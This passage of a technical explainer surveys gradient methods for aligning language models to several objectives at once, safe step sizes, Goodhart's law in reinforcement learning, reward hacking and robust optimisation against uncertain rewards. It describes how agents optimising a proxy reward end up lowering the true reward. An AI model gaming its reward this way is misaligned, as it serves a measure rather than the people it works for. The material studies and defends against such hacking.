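| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF (reward with a safety constraint) | 5.02 | 1.83 |
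| Reward weights that adapt during training | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, power 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, power 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both scores. The scoring models were also used in training, so the scores may partly reflect those models' quirks. GPT-4o, judging separate sets of questions, also rated GAPO with a power of 1 above Safe RLHF. The method with adaptive weights improved both scores without requiring each step to improve both. Gains on both scores over a whole training run therefore do not show that every step improved both.

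In theory, GAPO keeps strict unanimity. But storing full gradients for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer. Two objectives' gradients can be compatible in that layer and conflict elsewhere, so the guarantee does not cover updates to the whole model. A variant called P-GAPO drops unanimity and sums the unit gradients using weights the user chooses. In the two-gradient example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the direction (0.68, 0.16), which lowers u_2.

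### Weights based on the remaining loss

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) argues that scaling gradients to unit length discards useful information, because an objective that is almost satisfied then counts as much as one that is far from satisfied. The method divides each gradient by its objective's current loss, finds MGDA's weights for these scaled gradients, and applies the weights to the original gradients.

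In a first test on two functions of two variables that share a single best point, their method came within 0.01 of that point in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients and 1,201 for equal weights. Ordinary MGDA never reached it. It stalled near the curve where the second function is lowest, because the second gradient almost vanishes there and MGDA gives that gradient nearly all the weight.

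The main experiment trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate scoring model. The four objectives were instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best responses in the dataset. The net win rate, wins minus losses, rose by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma, the only significant overall gain among the five methods tested on that model. Gemma improved over the starting model on all four objectives, but only the gains in instruction following and helpfulness were statistically significant. Qwen's net win rate rose by 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for unit-length gradients.

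Vári-Kakas and colleagues apply the weights to the original gradients, so what they describe as a shared descent direction can lower one of the utilities. If the losses for the two gradients in our example were 1 and 10, the weights would be about 0.06 and 0.94, and the method would move along (−0.50, 0.75), which lowers u_1. Applying the same weights to the scaled gradients would raise both utilities. The experiments also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately and can turn a step out of the improvement cone even when the combined gradient lies inside it.

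### Staying close to the user's weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, let the user choose how much each objective matters. Their method, RACO, builds on an earlier one called CAGrad. It starts from the weighted average of the gradients, g_0, and looks nearby for a direction with a better worst case:

maximise min_i g_i·v, subject to |v − g_0| ≤ c|g_0|.

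Hu and colleagues note that the result is guaranteed to lie in the dual cone only if c is at least 1. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8, so RACO does not guarantee a direction that improves every utility. In the two-gradient example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, g_0 is (0.84, 0.08), and u_2 falls at a rate of 0.44 in that direction. If c is 0.4, u_2 still falls at a rate of about 0.10 even with the largest allowed correction.

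RACO also caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. Without this cap, Chen and colleagues found that the correction gave a large weight to the less-preferred objective, which they regard as overcorrection. They describe gradient directions in such large models as "particularly noisy". Someone who insists on unanimity may need a large correction in favour of an objective with a small weight to stop that objective from getting worse.

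Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with four to eight billion parameters. In one task, summaries had to be both good and short, but the better summary was the longer one in 60% of the training pairs. They compared RACO with a fixed weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training. When quality had a weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality on Llama, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

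GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 47% to 71% with equal weights, depending on the model and baseline.

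## How far can a move go before some candidate utility falls?

How far we can follow a common improving direction before some candidate utility falls depends on how fast the gradients change along the way, so a limit on that rate gives a safe distance.

Suppose no gradient changes by more than L per unit of distance. If we move a distance t along a unit direction v, the slope of u_i starts at g_i·v and falls by at most L for each unit travelled. Adding up the slope along the way gives

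u_i(x + tv) − u_i(x) ≥ t(g_i·v) − Lt²/2.

In the best direction, p/|p|, every slope starts at γ or more, so every utility gains at least

γt − Lt²/2.

This is positive for every t below 2γ/L. It is largest at t = γ/L, where it equals γ²/(2L). In the two-gradient example γ is 0.447, so if L is 1, every step shorter than about 0.89 raises both utilities, and a step of 0.447 raises each by at least 0.1.

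No better guarantee follows from γ and L alone. Suppose the two candidate utilities have ideal points at (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and each equals minus half the squared distance from its ideal point. At the origin, the gradients match those in the example, and L is 1. A step of length 0.447 from the origin to (0.2, 0.4) raises both utilities by 0.1. A step twice as long in the same direction reaches (0.4, 0.8), which is as far from both ideal points as the origin is, so both utilities return to their starting values.

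With infinitely many candidates, there may be no single L that works for all of them. This is why the utilities x − nx² from earlier had a common improving direction at 0 but no safe step.

### Candidates that curve at different rates

If each candidate has its own curvature limit L_i, the step is safe for candidate i as long as t is below 2(g_i·v)/L_i. The candidate with the lowest ratio of slope to curvature limit determines how far we can safely move. We can maximize that distance by dividing each gradient by its L_i before finding the shortest weighted average. Suppose L_1 is 1 and L_2 is 10 in the two-gradient example. The safe distance along (1, 2) is only 0.09, but dividing the gradients first gives a direction close to (1, 13), which is safe for 0.15. The units of the utilities don't matter here, just as they didn't when we divided gradients by their errors.

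*Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) presents two methods for the common case where L is unknown, one of which uses this scaling. The usual approach is to try a step, check every function and shorten the step until all of them improve enough, which can mean many checks and very short steps. Jiang's methods instead estimate L from how far each function's actual change on earlier steps fell short of the change its gradient predicted.

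The first few steps can lower a utility because the estimate may start too low. In the version with a single shared estimate, that estimate rises by at least a fixed factor whenever it proves much too low, which limits the number of bad steps. With a safety factor of 2, a first guess of 1 and a true L of 1,000, at most 17 steps can leave some utility no higher than before. Someone who can't accept even those steps needs an upper bound on L before starting, or a way to undo a bad step.

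### Shorter steps near the Pareto set

The safe distance shrinks to zero as the point approaches the Pareto set, because γ does. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, steps of up to 0.2 are safe, and the largest guaranteed gain is 0.005. With γ = 0.01, steps of up to 0.02 are safe, and the largest guaranteed gain is 0.00005. If the gradients have length one, γ = 0.01 also means that even the best direction is 89.4 degrees away from some gradient, so a turn of only 0.6 degrees in that gradient can bring its utility to the point where it starts to fall.

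Short steps can still make fast progress, since the Pareto set is also close. In the ideal-point example, a single step of γ/L reaches it. Overestimating L slows progress. If the assumed L is ten times too high, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and about a tenth of the original distance is still left after 22 steps.

Errors of up to ε in the gradients shorten the safe distance further, to 2(γ − ε)/L, where γ is now the estimated gap. The safe distance can reach zero even when a common improving direction still exists.

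### Goodhart's law as a bend in the path

When utilities are linear, as they are for lotteries, a move in a direction that improves every candidate utility cannot lower any of them until it reaches the boundary of the feasible set. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain why optimising an imperfect measure often helps at first and then does harm. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

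In reinforcement learning, a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. For any policy, let x list how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, and let R list the reward for each action in each state. The expected total reward is then R·x, which is linear in x even though it can be a complicated function of the policy.

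The possible lists x form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners all come from deterministic policies. With S states and A actions, its dimension is S(A − 1). Only the component of R parallel to the polytope affects the ranking of policies, and two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when these components point the same way. From here on, the angle between two rewards means the angle between these components.

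Suppose a designer doesn't know the true reward and trains the agent on a proxy. If the current policy is inside the polytope, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to follow its gradient, which also raises every reward less than 90 degrees from it. Eventually the path reaches the polytope's boundary and turns to follow it in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. This new direction can lower some of the rewards that had been rising.

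The smallest case with a bend has one state and three actions, A, B and C, so the polytope is a triangle of probabilities. The proxy gives A, B and C rewards of 3, 2 and 0, while the true reward function gives them 2, 3 and 0. The angle between the two reward functions is about 38 degrees.

| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B and C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
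| First wall | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |

The agent first reduces the probability of C, which is worthless under both rewards. Once that probability reaches zero, the agent can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to A, which lowers the true reward. No direction from that boundary improves both rewards. In a polytope with more dimensions, such a direction might still exist even after the path that raises the proxy fastest has begun to lower the true reward.

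The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight shortcut across the polytope would have been steeper than the earlier stretch, and the path would have followed that shortcut instead. Each bend turns the path further from the proxy's gradient, so the risk to other rewards grows as optimisation continues.

### A test for safe moves

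Suppose we trust that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, where θ is at most 90 degrees. Let c be the part of the proxy that lies within the polytope's space, and let x_A and x_B be the visit frequencies of two policies. Karwowski and colleagues' first theorem states that the move from A to B lowers at least one reward within θ of the proxy if and only if

c·(x_B − x_A) / |x_B − x_A| < sin θ · |c|.

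The left-hand side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, which equals |c| cos α if the move is at an angle α to c. The reward farthest in angle from the move is at α + θ to it, as with the earlier family of gradients around a central candidate. That reward falls when α + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is when cos α is less than sin θ.

So if θ is 30 degrees, the proxy must keep rising at no less than half its maximum rate, and if θ is 60 degrees, at no less than 87% of it. In the triangle, the proxy rises along the wall at only 33% of its maximum rate, so the second stretch is safe only if θ is at most 19 degrees. Because the rewards are linear, the test works for moves of any length.

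The matching rule for early stopping is to stop before the first step on which the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ · |c|. The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, so it would continue only while the gain was too low. With the correct rule, no reward within θ of the proxy falls on any step before the stop, and at least one would fall on the next step.

On the steepest path, this is the unanimity rule for the whole family of rewards. The worst outcome of a move depends only on its angle to c, so the safest available move is the one at the smallest angle to c, which is already the next step on the path. If that move fails the test, so does every other available move. Because the rewards are linear and the polytope is convex, no other policy, however distant, is then better for every reward in the family.

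### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each, they mixed two random rewards in different proportions to get ten proxies at varying angles to the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Falls were more common when the proxy was further from the true reward and less severe for short-sighted agents. The number of states made no clear difference.

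The 19.3% figure depends on the chosen mix of worlds and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real reward functions fail. It does show that the effect can occur without a complicated world or a clever agent.

Early stopping prevented every fall, but it often gave up a lot of the true reward. These are the losses with one of the two optimisation methods, and the other gave similar results:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
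|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Open grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The losses arise because the rule protects rewards that turn out not to be the true one. In the triangle, stopping at the first wall gives a true reward of 2.4 instead of 2, but if the proxy had been right, stopping there would have lost 0.4 of a possible 3. Some runs lost everything, while in others the loss was negative because full optimisation did more harm than stopping early.

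The hardest part is finding the angle between the two rewards, which the researchers could calculate in the simulations because they had chosen both. If the assumed θ is too small, the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy without limit. If it is too large, no reward in the family falls, but the agent stops sooner than it needs to.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that the agent follow the proxy until the test fails, then consult an expensive source, such as a human expert, for a better proxy and a smaller θ before continuing. They prove that if the source's errors shrink to zero, the agent reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many consultations.

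### Does the agent stop too early to be useful?

A commenter on an online forum guessed that an agent that avoids lowering any candidate reward would soon have to stop. Suppose an agent is learning to play a Mario game. The proxy rewards moving right, and another candidate reward function rewards falling into a pit. At first, learning to move right raises both rewards, because an agent that presses buttons at random never reaches the pit. When the agent later learns to jump over the pit, the second reward falls. An agent that won't lower any reward that rose at first would have to stop before the first obstacle.

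A reply pointed out that the agent needs to protect only the rewards within θ of the proxy, and that a bound on the angle can exclude a reward that conflicts with the proxy as much as the pit reward does. The angle is measured between visit frequencies over the whole game, not between the first changes in the policy, so two rewards that rise together early in training can still have a large angle between them. This answers the example only if there is reason to believe the bound. When asked where such a bound would come from, the person replying called it a big question and didn't rate any of the existing ideas.

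Another critic argued that real cases of Goodhart's law are not about small angles. When the British in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes failed completely as a proxy in that part of the space of possibilities.

The test can catch such a failure. Suppose the polytope has 100 dimensions, the proxy has the same slope in each, and the true reward matches it in 99 but is reversed in the last, which stands for snake farming. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is only 11.5 degrees. A move along the last dimension alone raises the proxy at 10% of its maximum rate. The threshold is sin 11.5°, or 20%, so the agent would refuse the move. Choosing θ is again the difficulty, because someone who had never thought of snake farms could easily have chosen 5 degrees, and the move would have passed.

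The angle also counts every state and action equally, whereas most policies visit only a few. One of the researchers says in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post about the paper, that the equal weighting follows naturally from the mathematics. It roughly amounts to assuming that the two rewards are similar across most states. Evidence from ordinary behaviour can't establish this similarity, since it covers only the states that such behaviour reaches.

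### Why almost no proxy is safe everywhere

A proxy needs no stopping rule if raising it never lowers the reward it stands in for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards "unhackable" if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It proves that when all policies are available, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

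The earlier formula for two candidates shows why. If the angle between two gradients is φ degrees, a share φ/180 of all directions raises one utility and lowers the other. For the two rewards in the triangle, that is 21%. The share is zero only if φ is zero, and then the rewards rank all policies the same way. The argument applies to any small region where moves in every direction are possible, so restricting the agent to nearly deterministic policies or to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help.

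With a finite set of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way round.

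Even the better proxy can fail if the robot acts at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a hackable proxy is arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, including disagreement over policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. An agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find such policies. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking in practice. Their result rules out a guarantee that covers all policies, so designers are left with limiting either the policies or the amount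 of optimisation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the second option in a different model. For any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe.

### Planning against a set of possible rewards

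Early stopping optimises the proxy and controls only when to stop. Newer methods choose a policy by its performance across a set of possible rewards, and many measure improvement from a reference policy already known to be acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns. The definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

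Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They scale each reward to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let a be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and D its distance from the reference policy. They prove that every reward in the set improves by at least

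r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − a²),

and their method looks for the policy that makes this as large as possible.

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r = cos θ and √(1 − r²) = sin θ. The bound is positive exactly when a/D is greater than sin θ. This is the earlier test for a safe move, but with a different measure of distance. With r = 0.4, the bound is positive only if the proxy rises at 92% or more of the fastest possible rate.

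The new measure is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight to a change in visit frequency the less often the reference policy visits that state and action. The two rewards therefore need to agree only where the reference policy goes, which is easier to check than agreement across all states. But the guarantee doesn't cover policies that do anything the reference policy never does, such as starting a snake farm.

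Liu and colleagues tested the method on five problems, including traffic control, a pandemic and the training of a language model. It achieved a higher worst-case reward than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which penalises distance from the reference policy, and its true reward was competitive. But they know of no principled way to choose r. They tried several values on each problem and kept the one with the highest worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, and they are not evidence of how well the proxy matches the true reward.

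Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a good language-model policy that a penalty on distance from the reference policy would have excluded, because it was too far away. The paper proposes training the reward model itself to be pessimistic instead, then optimising without the penalty.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead minimise the largest regret across the plausible rewards. Regret is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward. In their main test, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for people's true preferences. Their method reached a highest gold score of 1.43 during training, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms and 0.79 for ordinary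 worst-case optimisation.

The improvement comes from no longer requiring every candidate utility to rise. Suppose the current policy scores 0 on two candidate utilities, option X scores 1 on both, and option Y scores 10 on the first and −1 on the second. The worst-case rule chooses X, which raises both. But X has a regret of 9 if the first candidate is right, while Y's regret is at most 2. The regret rule therefore chooses Y, which lowers the second utility. This rule also needs both utilities to be measured in a common unit, because it compares a loss on one with a missed gain on the other.

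A softer form of pessimism lies between the average and the worst case. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), an imaginary adversary can make bad rewards more likely but pays a cost for departing from the designer's beliefs. An uncertain reward r then counts as

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over those beliefs and β sets how expensive the adversary's changes are. If r is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m − s²/(2β), so uncertainty lowers the score without vetoing the option.

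If both candidates in the example are equally likely, Y scores 3.1 when β is 10 and −0.3 when β is 1, while X scores 1 in both cases. The designer who sets β to 10 therefore chooses Y, accepting a possible loss of 1 for a possible gain of 10, and the designer who sets β to 1 chooses X. As β approaches zero, Y's score approaches −1, its value on the worse candidate, and the rule again judges each option only by its worst case.
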